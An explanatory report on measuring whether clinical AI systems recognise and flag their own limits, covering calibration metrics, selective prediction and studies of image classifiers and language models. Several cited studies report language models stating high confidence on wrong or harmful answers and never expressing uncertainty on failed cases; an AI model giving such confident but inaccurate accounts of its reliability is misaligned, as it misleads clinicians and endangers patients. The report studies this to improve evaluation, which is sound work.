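# Measuring Whether Clinical AI Systems Recognise and Flag Their Own Limits

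## What does it mean for a clinical AI system to recognise its limits?

Clinical artificial intelligence (AI) systems are computer programs that help clinicians diagnose patients, predict how an illness will go or choose a treatment. Evaluators mostly judge them by how often they are right. This doesn't measure whether a system signals that its answer for a particular patient may be wrong or that it should not be answering. Such signals matter a good deal once a system is in use. *Second opinion needed* (Kompa, Snoek and Beam, 2021) made an early case for estimating how uncertain each prediction is, so that a model can abstain (give no answer) when the uncertainty is high.

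In this report, "recognising its limits" describes how a system behaves and does not require it to know anything about itself. Evaluators can check whether the system's refusals, questions and warnings occur in the cases where it would otherwise make mistakes.

Most of the evidence concerns three kinds of system. Image classifiers sort scans or photographs into categories such as "disease" and "no disease". Imaging tools, including classifiers, account for 1,039 of the roughly 1,300 AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has authorised, according to Applied Radiation Oncology's *Radiology AI Tools Dominate Latest FDA Device Approvals* (2026). Risk models use data from a patient's record to estimate the probability of an outcome. Language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, take in text, and often images, and write text in response.

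A classifier or risk model usually produces a number with its answer, and a developer can turn that number into a warning, whereas a chatbot's uncertainty normally has to show in its wording. The risk model in *Psychosis Prognosis Predictor*, for instance, combines the probability that a patient will recover from a first psychotic episode with the uncertainty of that probability. It then returns one of seven results, from "definite no-remission" to "definite remission", with "unsure" in the middle.

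Evaluators test all of these systems in the same basic way, by comparing their answers with a reference standard, which is the diagnosis or answer they treat as correct. Accuracy is the share of all cases that the system gets right. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease whom the system correctly identifies, and specificity is the share of patients without the disease whom it correctly identifies as free of it. All three are averages over a group. A system with 90% accuracy is wrong on one case in ten, but that figure doesn't help a doctor tell which one.

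### Five kinds of limit and what to do about each

A system can go wrong for quite different reasons, and the useful response depends on the reason.

Sometimes a clinical AI system receives an image it cannot use, and it should reject the image so that staff can take another or refer the patient. Many examples come from diabetic retinopathy, the damage that diabetes does to the retina, because photographs of the retina often come out badly. In *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings*, Duggal, Chauhan and colleagues (2025) tried an AI screening tool at a health centre in Punjab. Human graders judged 50 of 686 eyes impossible to assess from the photographs. The tool accepted 46 of those 50, including all 21 that had cataracts, a clouding of the lens that needs attention in its own right. IDx-DR, a retinopathy system that the FDA approved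 in 2018 to work without a doctor reading the image, has "insufficient quality" as one of its three possible results, according to Innolitics' *IDx-DR v2.3*, a summary of the FDA file.

A case is out of scope if it differs from those the system was built or approved for, even if the image is perfectly sharp. The FDA file restricts IDx-DR to adults with diabetes who have no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy, but none of the system's three results covers a patient outside that description, so the clinic has to check that each patient fits it. Children are the standard example of out-of-scope patients. Laborie, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of adult-trained artificial intelligence models in paediatric imaging*, reviewed 20 studies that used adult-trained imaging tools on children, and all but two of the studies reported worse performance. Sensitivity for lung nodules fell from 68–100%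 in adults to 26–68% in children. When a case is out of scope, the system should defer, which means abstaining and passing the case to a clinician.

A system may also lack information it needs. *CURE-AI*, a design proposal, gives the example of a patient with high blood sugar whose glucose sensor has not uploaded the last 12 hours of readings. An ordinary language model tells the clinician to start insulin, while the proposed system pauses the recommendation and requests the readings. Asking is appropriate when information is missing because the answer would resolve the doubt. Maximin Lange of King's College London, interviewed in Managed Healthcare Executive's *Overcoming the overconfidence problem* (2026), saw language models give fluent recommendations when a careful clinician would have wanted to know more. His group developed a framework called BODHI to correct this. In tests on written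 case descriptions, it raised the rate at which one model asked an appropriate clarifying question from under 8% to 97%, and another's from zero to about 74%. These results suggest that the models could already ask such questions but rarely or never did so by default. However, the rate of asking alone does not show whether a system asks only when something is missing or asks every time.

Other cases remain uncertain even when the system has every relevant fact. Two treatments may have equally good evidence behind them, or a shadow on a film may have two plausible readings. *Objective Evaluation of Deep Uncertainty Predictions for COVID-19 Detection* (Asgharnezhad, Shamsi and colleagues, 2020) cites disagreement rates of 25% between radiologists and 20% between a radiologist's current and earlier readings. Some of the "errors" that evaluators count may therefore be disagreements with one particular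 expert. In these cases, the system should still answer, because a refusal would withhold useful work. It should set out the competing possibilities and add an uncertainty flag, a warning that the answer may be wrong or incomplete. Language models seem weak at this. Managed Healthcare Executive reports that Marc Succi of Harvard Medical School and colleagues tested 21 of them on 29 case descriptions and found them much better at naming the final diagnosis than at keeping a broad list of candidates open.

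Finally, a case may be beyond the system's ability even when the image is good, the patient is in scope, no information is missing and there is a definite answer. Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan (2026), in *ClinEdge*, tested the public versions of seven AI products, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, on 32 real cases, nearly all involving orthopaedics and radiology. They chose cases with some feature likely to make a hurried reader get them wrong. One was a 73-year-old woman with a painful, swollen knee after a fall, three years after a knee replacement. All seven products failed this case. Most reported a fracture around the implant, but from the same X-ray some placed it in the thigh bone and others in the shin bone.

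Across the whole set, the physician graders passed 47 of 224 answers, or 21%. No product expressed uncertainty, asked for better images or declined to answer on any case it failed. The set is small and deliberately hard, and no physicians answered the same cases for comparison, so the 21% does not indicate everyday performance. The lack of expressed uncertainty is more informative, because one would expect it most on hard cases.

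When a case is beyond the system's ability, the system should defer or, if it answers at all, flag the limit. Outside checks help less with this limit than with any other. A separate program can test whether an image is blurred, and a clerk can check a patient's age, but a case beyond the system's ability shows no outward sign of a problem.

### Which doubts would more data remove?

Researchers usually divide uncertainty into two types. *Before the Clinic* (2025), a set of design principles for health-care AI, gives the common definitions. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise in the data or the complexity of the patient. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the limitations of the model, and *Before the Clinic* treats it as the signal to abstain. Many researchers add that epistemic uncertainty is the part that more data would remove.

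However, "more data" can mean either more facts about this patient, such as a blood test, or more patients for the model to learn from. When information is missing, the system needs more facts about the patient. Training on more patients may help when a case is beyond the system's ability. Neither helps when a case is ambiguous even with full information, at least until medical knowledge advances.

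Adding more patients to the training data may not reduce a model's uncertainty if they are the wrong patients. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves this with a minimal example. In a clinical version of that example, a hidden fact with two equally likely values determines the diagnosis in children but makes no difference in adults, and all the training cases are adults. The usual measure of epistemic uncertainty is the amount of information that the hidden fact carries about the answer. For a child, this is one full bit (log 2 in the proof's notation) however many adults are added to the training data, but a single child's case reduces it to zero. The usual measure therefore classes all of this uncertainty as epistemic, while none of it is epistemic under the usual definition, "removable with more training data". Young concludes that we should distinguish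 between uncertainty that no data would remove, uncertainty that more of the same data would remove, and uncertainty that only data from elsewhere would remove.

The example is extreme because the training data contain no children. If the data include a few, learning is possible but slow, and Young shows that the number of cases needed is inversely proportional to the share of children. If one training patient in 10,000 is a child, a dataset of a few thousand patients helps very little. Doubt about out-of-scope cases is therefore a reason for developers to collect data from different patients.

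What clinicians want from an uncertain system may depend on why it is uncertain. LaRocco, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *The Clinician's Veto*, asked 136 US clinicians about software that would prescribe medicines on its own and pass uncertain cases to them. When the evidence did not clearly favour one treatment, 71% wanted to see the competing options and 15% wanted no recommendation. When the software had seen too few similar patients, the share wanting no recommendation rose to 47%, still short of a majority, while 37% wanted the options. Most respondents came from a single hospital system, and the survey measured their preferences, not whether they would decide better with one display than the other.

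### Two systems with the same accuracy

Suppose that two systems each read 1,000 cases, make 100 errors and flag 150 cases. Both have an accuracy of 90%.

System A's flags catch 80 of its 100 errors, leaving 20 among the 850 unflagged cases, or 2.4%. System B's flags are unrelated to its errors. Because it flags 15% of all cases, it catches about 15 of its 100 errors by chance and leaves the other 85 among its 850 unflagged cases. That is 10%, the same error rate it would have had with no flags. A doctor who double-checks the flagged cases and trusts the rest is much safer with System A.

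Accuracy alone cannot show whether a clinical AI system recognises its limits, and neither can a comparison with physicians that scores only accuracy. Such comparisons are common, and *Comparing Diagnostic Accuracy of Clinical Professionals and Large Language Models* is a meta-analysis of them. OpenEvidence's *Systematic Review of 519 Evaluations of LLMs Used in Healthcare* summarises a broader review of evaluations from 2022 to 2024, which found that most looked at accuracy and few at matters such as uncertainty. *Large language models in healthcare*, a later review, still finds that only a minority of studies report whether a model's confidence matches its correctness.

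To see the difference, an evaluator has to sort answers by both whether they were right and whether the system flagged them. Asgharnezhad and colleagues made a table of this kind for software that looked for COVID-19 on chest X-rays. The version below uses plainer names and the numbers from the example.

| | Flagged | Unflagged |
|---|---|---|
| Answer wrong | Caught error (A: 80, B: 15) | Silent failure (A: 20, B: 85) |
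| Answer right | Needless flag (A: 70, B: 135) | Clean answer (A: 830, B: 765) |

A silent failure is a wrong answer that comes without any uncertainty flag. In *Understanding Silent Failures in Medical Image Classification*, Bungert, Kobelke and Jaeger (2023) use the term for a wrong classification with a high confidence score. A confidence score is a number that a system attaches to an answer, and it should be higher when the answer is more likely to be right. They point out that silent failures can still occur when a system is perfectly calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches the share of its answers that are right.

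Asgharnezhad and colleagues treat the flag as a diagnostic test for errors. Flag sensitivity is the share of errors that are flagged, flag specificity is the share of right answers that are not flagged, and flag precision is the share of flags that fall on errors. They also define an overall score, the share of all cases that are either flagged errors or unflagged right answers. Adding two trivial systems that make the same 100 errors shows the limits of each measure.

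| | System A | System B | Never flags | Flags every case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent failures | 20 | 85 | 100 | 0 |
| Needless flags | 70 | 135 | 0 | 900 |
| Flag sensitivity | 80% | 15% | 0% | 100% |
| Flag specificity | 92% | 85% | 100% | 0% |
| Flag precision | 53% | 10% | none | 10% |
| Overall score | 91% | 78% | 90% | 10% |

Evaluators need to report silent failures and needless flags side by side. Counting only silent failures favours a system that flags every case and leaves all the work to the doctor, while counting only needless flags favours a system that never flags any. The overall score is a poor substitute for the two counts because right answers outnumber wrong ones nine to one, so a system with no flags scores 90%, one point below System A. Most systems can also lower one count while raising the other by moving the cut-off at which a flag appears, so a single table describes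 only one setting.

When a system flags an answer that was right, somebody still has to review the case. Asgharnezhad and colleagues call this outcome "fortunate" because the answer was right, and for the patient it may be. Poschkamp, Kantz and colleagues (2025), in *Customizing AI‐based screening with real‐world data*, measured how much extra work this can create. They photographed the eyes of 1,716 diabetic patients at a German clinic without pupil-widening drops, and had ophthalmologists examine every patient as the reference standard. IDx-DR rejected the images of 438 patients (25.5%). A rival product, RetCAD, flagged poor images in 120 patients (7%) but still gave a score.

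IDx-DR had a sensitivity of 90% for retinopathy beyond the mild stage on the images it accepted, but only 53% over all patients. Of the 313 patients with the condition, it detected 165, missed 18 and returned no result for 130, some because it rejected the images and some because the clinic did not have a full set. Whether those 130 count as failures depends on what happens to the patients next. If the clinic sends everyone without a result to an ophthalmologist, IDx-DR leads to 900 referrals and misses 2 severe cases. RetCAD on its maker's settings leads to 369 referrals and misses 13 severe cases, in part because it is less sensitive on the images themselves.

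Outright refusals are also harder to assess than flags. RetCAD's flags can go into the two-by-two table because each comes with an answer that can be marked right or wrong. IDx-DR gives no answer when it rejects an image, so nobody can say how many of its 438 rejections prevented an error and how many were unnecessary. Poschkamp and colleagues' results hint that fewer might have been enough. When they lowered RetCAD's referral threshold, it missed only 2 severe cases, as IDx-DR had, with 766 referrals to IDx-DR's 900. However, they chose that threshold on the same patients they tested it on.

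## Does the system's stated confidence match how often it is right?

Many uncertainty flags appear when a confidence score falls below a cut-off, so they depend on the quality of the score. Whether or not a score is calibrated, it can rank errors well, which means that wrong answers tend to get lower scores than right ones.

To decide which answers to flag, a system only needs to rank them well by how likely they are to be wrong. But calibration matters once a clinician reads the confidence figure and acts on it. In *Large Language Model Uncertainty Measurement and Calibration for Medical Diagnosis and Treatment*, Savage, Wang and colleagues give the example of a system that shows 99% confidence when only 80% of such answers are right. A doctor who believes the figure may stop looking for other diagnoses too early.

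### Where a confidence score comes from

A typical image classifier produces a confidence score as a by-product. Its last step computes a raw value z for each class and converts these values into probabilities that add up to 1, with the formula pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σ exp(zⱼ). The largest probability serves as the confidence score. An evaluator needs only the system's full output to obtain it, though a commercial product may display just the final category. The score's weakness is that the probabilities cover only the classes the developer chose. A classifier with the classes "pneumonia" and "no pneumonia" will divide 100% between them even if the X-ray shows a knee.

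Developers can also train several versions of a model, known as an ensemble, and treat disagreement among them as a sign of uncertainty. This multiplies the computation needed, which is why Savage and colleagues left ensembles out of their tests as impractical for clinical use. Models trained on the same data also tend to share gaps. If that data included no children's scans, the models may all give the same wrong answer for a child.

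One source of confidence scores for language models is token probabilities. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and computes a probability for every possible next token. In a multiple-choice test, the probability of the chosen letter can serve as the confidence score. Not every company gives evaluators access to these probabilities, so Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2025) had to leave Claude and Gemini out of *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*.

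Token probabilities are harder to interpret when the answer is longer than a single letter. Tang and Chen (2026) point out in *OmniMed-Jev* that these probabilities describe the next piece of text, not the diagnosis. A model might split its probability between "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction", two names for the same thing, and so appear unsure when it is not. Tang and Chen instead trained a model to assign probabilities to a fixed list of candidate answers. In three of four kinds of task, its reliability error was 9 to 126 times lower than that of the same base model trained to write its answers, while accuracy was similar. Their model also learned from more detailed labels, which may explain part of the improvement, and free-text answers do not come with a fixed list of candidates.

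Another approach is to ask the same question many times. Language models choose their words partly at random, so an unsure model should give varying answers. If 15 of 20 answers agree, the confidence score is 75%. This requires only ordinary access to the model, but it takes 20 times as many queries, and with free text someone must judge which answers mean the same thing. It fails when a model makes the same mistake every time. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* found that even the best models it tested, including o1 and DeepSeek-R1, were overconfident by this measure.

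The simplest method is to ask the model to state its confidence as a number, which requires only a chat window. But the model generates that number as it generates any other text, and the number may barely vary between cases. In *Zero-shot multimodal large language models underperform a domain-trained CNN baseline*, a test on children's wrist X-rays, the now outdated Gemini 1.5 Pro gave a confidence of 90 for 99.4% of the images.

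### How to measure calibration

A reliability diagram shows calibration visually. The evaluator sorts answers into bins by confidence, often ten bins of equal width, and plots the share of right answers in each bin against that bin's average confidence. A perfectly calibrated system produces points on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence, and points above it indicate underconfidence.

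Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number. It is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, with each bin weighted by its share of the answers:

ECE = Σ (nₘ / n) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

Here nₘ is the number of answers in bin m and n is the total. Suppose a system gives 100 answers at three levels of confidence.

| Confidence | Answers | Right | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
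|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 50 | 45 (90%) | 0.05 | 0.50 × 0.05 = 0.025 |
| 80% | 30 | 21 (70%) | 0.10 | 0.30 × 0.10 = 0.030 |
| 60% | 20 | 12 (60%) | 0 | 0.20 × 0 = 0 |

The ECE is 0.055, so confidence is off by 5.5 percentage points on average.

Now suppose a second system gives the same answers but assigns each one a confidence of 78%. Since 78 of the 100 answers are right, its ECE is zero. Yet its confidence is useless for finding errors, because right and wrong answers have the same score.

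Evaluators usually measure error ranking with the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 1 means perfect ranking and 0.5 means none. The first system scores 0.69 and the second 0.5. (Many medical papers also use AUROC for how well a system separates sick from healthy patients, which is a different matter.)

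The Brier score reflects both properties. For each answer, the evaluator takes the difference between the confidence and the result (1 if right, 0 if wrong) and squares it, then averages the squares. Lower scores are better. The first system scores 0.160 and the second 0.172, so the first does better on the Brier score but worse on ECE. A system that always gives 50% confidence scores 0.25 however accurate it is, so 0.25 is a useful baseline. In *ECG-based detection of occlusion myocardial infarction*, a study of heart tracings, Gemini scored 0.400. Its average confidence was 93.9% when it was right and 92.7% when it was wrong.

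The calibration slope, which is more common for risk models, shows whether confidence scores are too extreme. The evaluator converts each score c into log-odds, log(c / (1 − c)), and fits a logistic regression that uses them to predict whether the answer was right or, for a risk model, whether the outcome occurred. A slope of 1 is ideal, and a slope below 1 means the scores are too extreme. The first system's slope is about 0.72. The second has no slope because its confidence never varies.

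### Six language models on the same medical questions

*Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models* (Boie, Reis and colleagues, 2026) measured stated confidence by medical specialty. The researchers drew 100 questions from each of 20 specialties in MedMCQA, a large collection of multiple-choice questions at the level of a medical degree, and gave all 2,000 to six models. Each model first answered and explained its choice. The researchers then sent the question and answer back and asked for a confidence score from 0 to 100. The results below are averages over the 20 specialties, with the standard deviation between specialties in brackets.

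| Model | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.6% | 0.060 (0.019) |
| GPT-5 | 91.1% | 0.063 (0.030) |
| GPT-5-mini | 88.6% | 0.091 (0.038) |
| GPT-5-nano | 84.6% | 0.092 (0.040) |
| Gemini 2.5 | 90.4% | 0.094 (0.034) |
| GPT-4o | 85.7% | 0.127 (0.063) |

The models ranked differently on accuracy and calibration. Gemini 2.5 came second in accuracy but fifth in calibration because it was overconfident. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest expected calibration error (ECE) but came third in accuracy.

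Calibration differed more between specialties than between models. Averaged over the six models, ECE ranged from 0.041 for skin diseases to 0.141 for social and preventive medicine, where the models were consistently overconfident. Boie and colleagues suggest that preventive medicine may have more questions with debatable answers, but they did not control for question difficulty or style.

Some of the measured error is probably noise. Each specialty's figure is based on only 100 questions, and chance gaps between confidence and accuracy do not cancel out because ECE ignores their direction. In a sample of 100, a perfectly calibrated model that gave half its answers at 85% confidence and half at 95% would still have an average ECE of about 0.03. The difference of 0.003 between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 is therefore too small to rank them. The wording of the request may also have affected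 the measured error, since it asked models to "rate the uncertainty" of an answer on a scale where 100 meant certain.

Boie and colleagues also write that an ECE of 0.10 means at least one decision in ten is confidently wrong, which doesn't follow because ECE counts underconfidence too. A model that gave every answer 90% confidence and got them all right would have an ECE of 0.10 and no errors. The study also doesn't report an AUROC for error ranking, so its main results don't show whether flags based on the models' confidence scores would catch mistakes. The companies have since replaced all six models with newer ones.

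### Do other sources of confidence work better?

In tests on older models, the probability a model gave its chosen answer (token probability) usually predicted errors better than its stated confidence did. Bentegeac and colleagues compared the two measures in nine language models, using 2,522 questions from the US medical licensing examination. Typical stated confidence ranged from 90 to 100, depending on the model. The AUROC for error ranking was 0.51 to 0.70 for stated confidence and 0.71 to 0.87 for token probability, which did better in every model.

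For GPT-4o, the most accurate of the nine models, the benefit of using token probability depends on the measure. It raised the AUROC from 0.70 to 0.87 but improved the Brier score only from 0.10 to 0.09. The model was right 89% of the time, so a high confidence score was usually close to the result even if it did little to separate right answers from wrong ones.

Savage and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two Llama models on open-ended cases, and physicians marked the answers. They ran each case 15 times and measured agreement between the answers in two ways. GPT-4 counted how many matched the most common answer, and software compared the texts numerically. Repeated sampling generally distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than token probabilities or stated confidence did, with an AUROC of up to 0.79 for diagnosis. The numerical comparison distinguished them best but was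 badly calibrated, because nearly all its values lay between 0.8 and 1. A hospital could correct those values if it had enough cases with known answers. Most methods did worse on treatment questions, perhaps because several treatments may be partly right.

A later comparison, *Mind the Gap* (Testoni and Calixto, 2025), covered ten open models and 1,810 questions. Repeated sampling again did best overall. With that method, the confidence scores of the smallest model, Llama-3.2-3B, separated right answers from wrong ones better than any other model's, but were among the worst calibrated.

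The evidence is less clear for newer models. In *Confidence Measurement Metrics in Multimodal Large Language Models for Ultrasound-Based Radiology Cases*, Han, Shin and colleagues (2026) ran 94 multiple-choice cases 20 times each. They compared three measures of confidence: the confidence stated with the first answer, the share of answers that agreed with the majority, and a combined score. For the combined score, they multiplied the share of answers choosing each option by the average confidence stated for that option, then took the highest result. If 12 of 20 answers chose option A with an average confidence of 80%, option A scored 48%.

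| Model | First stated confidence: AUROC / ECE | Agreement: AUROC / ECE | Combined: AUROC / ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.71 / 0.340 | 0.67 / 0.304 | 0.68 / 0.192 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.53 / 0.208 | 0.79 / 0.168 | 0.83 / 0.122 |
| GPT-5 | 0.72 / 0.176 | 0.74 / 0.206 | 0.77 / 0.098 |
| GPT-4o | 0.60 / 0.468 | 0.58 / 0.413 | 0.63 / 0.356 |

Repeated sampling helped Gemini 3 Pro a great deal but made little difference to error ranking in the other three models, given how uncertain estimates from 94 cases are. The combined score had a lower ECE than the other two scores for every model. Part of that gain may come simply from multiplying two numbers below 1, which gives a smaller number and so lowers confidence that was too high. Han and colleagues also developed the formula on the same cases they used to test it.

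Asking the model the same question repeatedly is slow. GPT-5 took 71 seconds on average to give one answer and 29 minutes to give 20, although about ten repeats were enough for stable results. That delay may be acceptable for a difficult scan that can wait a few hours, but hardly in an emergency department.

### Results from models tested in 2026

Abou-Bakr, Saad and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Multimodal Large Language Models for Four-Class Benchmark*, found that results for calibration and error ranking differed sharply. They gave Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini Pro 3 the histories and photographs of 200 patients, each with one of four blistering diseases that affect the mouth. The models had to choose one of the four diseases, give each a probability and state their confidence as low (under 50%), moderate (50–79%) or high (80% or more). The reference diagnoses were based partly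 on biopsy results, which the models did not see.

Claude was right in 92% of cases and Gemini in 86%. Gemini was much better calibrated, with an expected calibration error (ECE, where lower is better) of 0.083 compared with Claude's 0.251. However, their stated confidence levels suggest that Claude is the better choice for finding errors.

| Stated confidence | Claude Opus 4.7: right / answers | Gemini Pro 3: right / answers |
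|---|---|---|
| Low | 4 / 18 | none given |
| Moderate | 92 / 94 | 52 / 72 |
| High | 88 / 88 | 120 / 128 |

If a clinic flagged only Claude's low-confidence answers, it would catch 14 of 16 errors and also flag 4 correct answers. Gemini never stated low confidence, so the clinic would have to flag its moderate-confidence answers. That would catch 20 of 28 errors and also flag 52 correct answers. The AUROC for error ranking, calculated from these counts, is 0.96 for Claude and 0.71 for Gemini. Underconfidence probably explains much of Claude's poor ECE, as 98% of its moderate-confidence answers were right.

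This setting was easier than a clinic because every patient had one of the four diseases on the list. In 12 of its 16 errors, Claude confused the same two similar diseases, so the result may reflect that one difficult distinction more than Claude's confidence in general.

Other 2026 results are less encouraging. *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and the older GPT-4o-mini on photographs that patients had taken themselves. Each model's confidence in its leading diagnosis hardly changed from case to case. It correlated only weakly (0.05 to 0.18) with the confidence of three dermatologists on the same cases, so it was of little use for identifying difficult photographs. When Gemini rated its confidence five out of five, at least one of the dermatologists had listed the same diagnosis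 only 67% of the time.

Tests outside medicine cover some more recent models. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.6-sol gave 123 answers with a stated confidence of 90 or more. Their average confidence was 98.5%, but only 83% were right. *ConfidenceBench* (2026), however, shows clear improvement between generations. ECE fell from 0.198 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.086 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and from 0.141 for Claude Opus 4.5 to 0.069 for Claude Opus 4.6. A human tester still had the lowest ECE. Calibration can evidently change a lot between versions, so a hospital cannot assume that figures for an old model apply to its replacement.

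### Why the same system can get different results

ECE depends on how the evaluator draws the bins. Suppose a system gives 50 answers at 82% confidence, of which 36 are right (72%), and 50 at 88%, of which 49 are right (98%). With ten equal bins, all 100 answers fall in the same bin, where average confidence and accuracy are both 85%, so the ECE is zero. With twenty equal bins, the two groups fall in separate bins, each with a 10-point gap between confidence and accuracy, so the ECE is 0.10. Bentegeac and colleagues used adaptive bins, which adjust to where the answers lie, to reduce this problem. Han and colleagues warn that their own ten-bin figures may be unstable, because 94 cases can leave some bins almost empty.

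The Brier score needs no bins but comes in several versions. Some studies score only the chosen answer, while others, such as *Would an LLM Match into a Residency?* (2026), include the probability of every option. For the same answers from Claude Opus 4.7, Abou-Bakr and colleagues report 0.104 for the chosen diagnosis and 0.047 when they average over all four diseases. Brier scores from different studies are therefore comparable only if the studies used the same version.

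Calibration errors can also cancel out between groups of patients. A system could give every answer 90% confidence and be right for 92% of 900 adults and 72% of 100 children. Its overall accuracy would be exactly 90%, so its pooled ECE would be zero, although it would be overconfident by 18 points for children. *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026) reports on a model that was mildly underconfident overall. But when signs of moderate Alzheimer-type disease appeared alongside conflicting information, the model was right in only 4 of 9 trials, with an average confidence of 73%. Nine trials are weak evidence, but the pooled figure would not have shown this possible overconfidence at all.

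Pooled figures also treat trivial and dangerous errors alike, so they can look good even when a model is highly confident in answers that could harm patients. In *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs*, Shin, Park and colleagues (2026) asked three models to answer simulated patients' questions about radiology reports and identified 131 answers with clinically significant misinformation. Confidence was at least 8 out of 10 for 62% of these answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 94% from GPT-4o mini and 100% from Grok 4.

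Calibration can also change when a system moves to a place where the disease is more or less common. Suppose that half the patients in the original hospital had the disease, and that the system's probabilities were perfectly calibrated there. At a new clinic only 10% have it, but sick and healthy patients otherwise look the same as before. The correct probability then follows from Bayes' rule:

new odds = old odds × (new prevalence odds / old prevalence odds)

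A probability of 80% corresponds to odds of 4:1. The odds of having the disease before the scan have dropped from 1:1 to 1:9, so the odds after the scan drop from 4:1 to 4:9, a probability of 31%. The system still shows 80%. It separates sick from healthy patients as well as before, but the probability it shows is now far too high. Abou-Bakr and colleagues show that the mix of diseases also affects accuracy. When they re-weighted their results to an illustrative mix with fewer cases of the disease that caused most errors, Claude's accuracy rose from 92.0% to 96.8%, although none of its answers changed.

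Hospitals can often correct poor calibration if they have local cases with known answers. One common method, temperature scaling, divides a model's raw values by a single constant before converting them into probabilities, making all the probabilities more or less extreme. *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (2026) found that this removed most of the calibration error in two overconfident language models, but that letting models skip their least confident answers helped substantially only with the most accurate model. Rescaling adds no information about which answers are wrong, so if a system's confidence scores poorly separate right answers from wrong ones, they will still do so afterwards.

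## How many errors are avoided when the system may decline cases?

In selective prediction, an AI system gives every case a provisional answer and a confidence score. The developer or the clinic chooses a threshold, and the system answers the cases that score above it and defers the rest to a clinician.

Coverage is the share of cases the system answers itself, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers. If Systems A and B from the earlier example each deferred the 150 of 1,000 cases they flagged, both would have 85% coverage. System A's selective risk would be 2.4%, while System B's would be 10% because its flags were unrelated to its errors. Evaluators need to report both coverage and selective risk, because a system can achieve a very low selective risk by answering hardly any cases.

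### When is it worth deferring a case?

C. K. Chow studied this question in 1957 for machines that read printed characters. Chow's rule weighs the cost of an error against the cost of a deferral. Suppose that a right answer costs nothing, a wrong answer costs 1 and a deferral costs d. If an answer has a chance p of being right, giving it costs 1 − p on average, while deferring costs d. The system should therefore answer only when 1 − p is less than d, which is the same as

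p > 1 − d

If a wrong answer counts 20 times as heavily against the system as a clinician's review, d is 0.05 and the system should answer only when it has more than a 95% chance of being right. If d is 0.5 or more, a system with two possible answers should never defer, because the more likely answer always has at least a 50% chance of being right.

The rule works only if p is the true chance of being right, which requires calibrated confidence scores. It also treats all errors as equally harmful, which is rarely true in medicine. Suppose that the harm of wrongly reporting "no cancer" is scored as 1, of wrongly reporting "cancer" as 0.1 and of deferring as 0.05. By the same reasoning, the clinic then needs a separate confidence threshold for each answer. It should accept "no cancer" only when the chance of cancer is below 5%, accept "cancer" when it is above 50%, and defer everything in between.

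Deferring a case also carries the risk that whoever receives it gets it wrong. In *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model*, Li (2026) tested a small language model that reads reports of clinical trials and classifies each result as an increase, a decrease or no significant difference. On its own, the model was right 92.7% of the time. Passing its least confident 10% of answers to a larger general-purpose model raised the combined accuracy to 93.4%, a gain too small to be sure of. Passing on 20% lowered the combined accuracy to 91.7%, because the larger model was less accurate than the small one.

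*Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (Albzour and Lam, 2026) traces how the idea developed after Chow. El-Yaniv and Wiener formalised the trade-off between risk and coverage in 2010. Geifman and El-Yaniv applied it to deep neural networks in 2017, with a method for choosing a threshold that controls the risk. Two years later they built SelectiveNet, a network that learns to classify and to abstain at the same time. Many systems still use a simpler measure, the probability of the top class, to decide when to abstain.

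### Drawing a risk-coverage curve

An evaluator can judge the confidence scores themselves by trying every threshold instead of picking one. The evaluator ranks the cases from most to least confident, then accepts them one at a time, recalculating the selective risk after each. Suppose a system reads ten cases and its errors are at ranks 7, 9 and 10.

| Cases answered | Coverage | Errors among them | Selective risk | Errors as a share of all ten cases |
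|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 6 | 10–60% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | 70% | 1 | 0.143 | 0.1 |
| 8 | 80% | 1 | 0.125 | 0.1 |
| 9 | 90% | 2 | 0.222 | 0.2 |
| 10 | 100% | 3 | 0.300 | 0.3 |

Plotting selective risk against coverage gives the risk-coverage curve. The area under it (AURC) summarises the curve in one number, and lower is better. For a finite set of cases, it is the average of the selective risks at each step:

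AURC = (R₁ + R₂ + … + R_N) / N

Here R_k is the selective risk after accepting k cases and N is the number of cases. In the example, the AURC is 0.079. A perfect ranking would put the three errors at ranks 8, 9 and 10 and give 0.065. The difference of 0.014 is the excess AURC. A random ranking would average 0.30, the overall error rate, so this system's ranking is close to perfect.

In *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) proposed averaging the last column of the table instead. They call this average the area under the generalised risk-coverage curve (AUGRC). It is 0.070 here, and a perfect ranking would give 0.060.

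The two areas differ in what they divide the errors by. Selective risk divides by the number of cases the system answers, so it matters to a patient who has received an answer and wants to know how likely it is to be wrong. Generalised risk divides by the number of all patients, so it gives the share of them who receive a wrong answer that no clinician checks. AUGRC is the average of that share over all thresholds.

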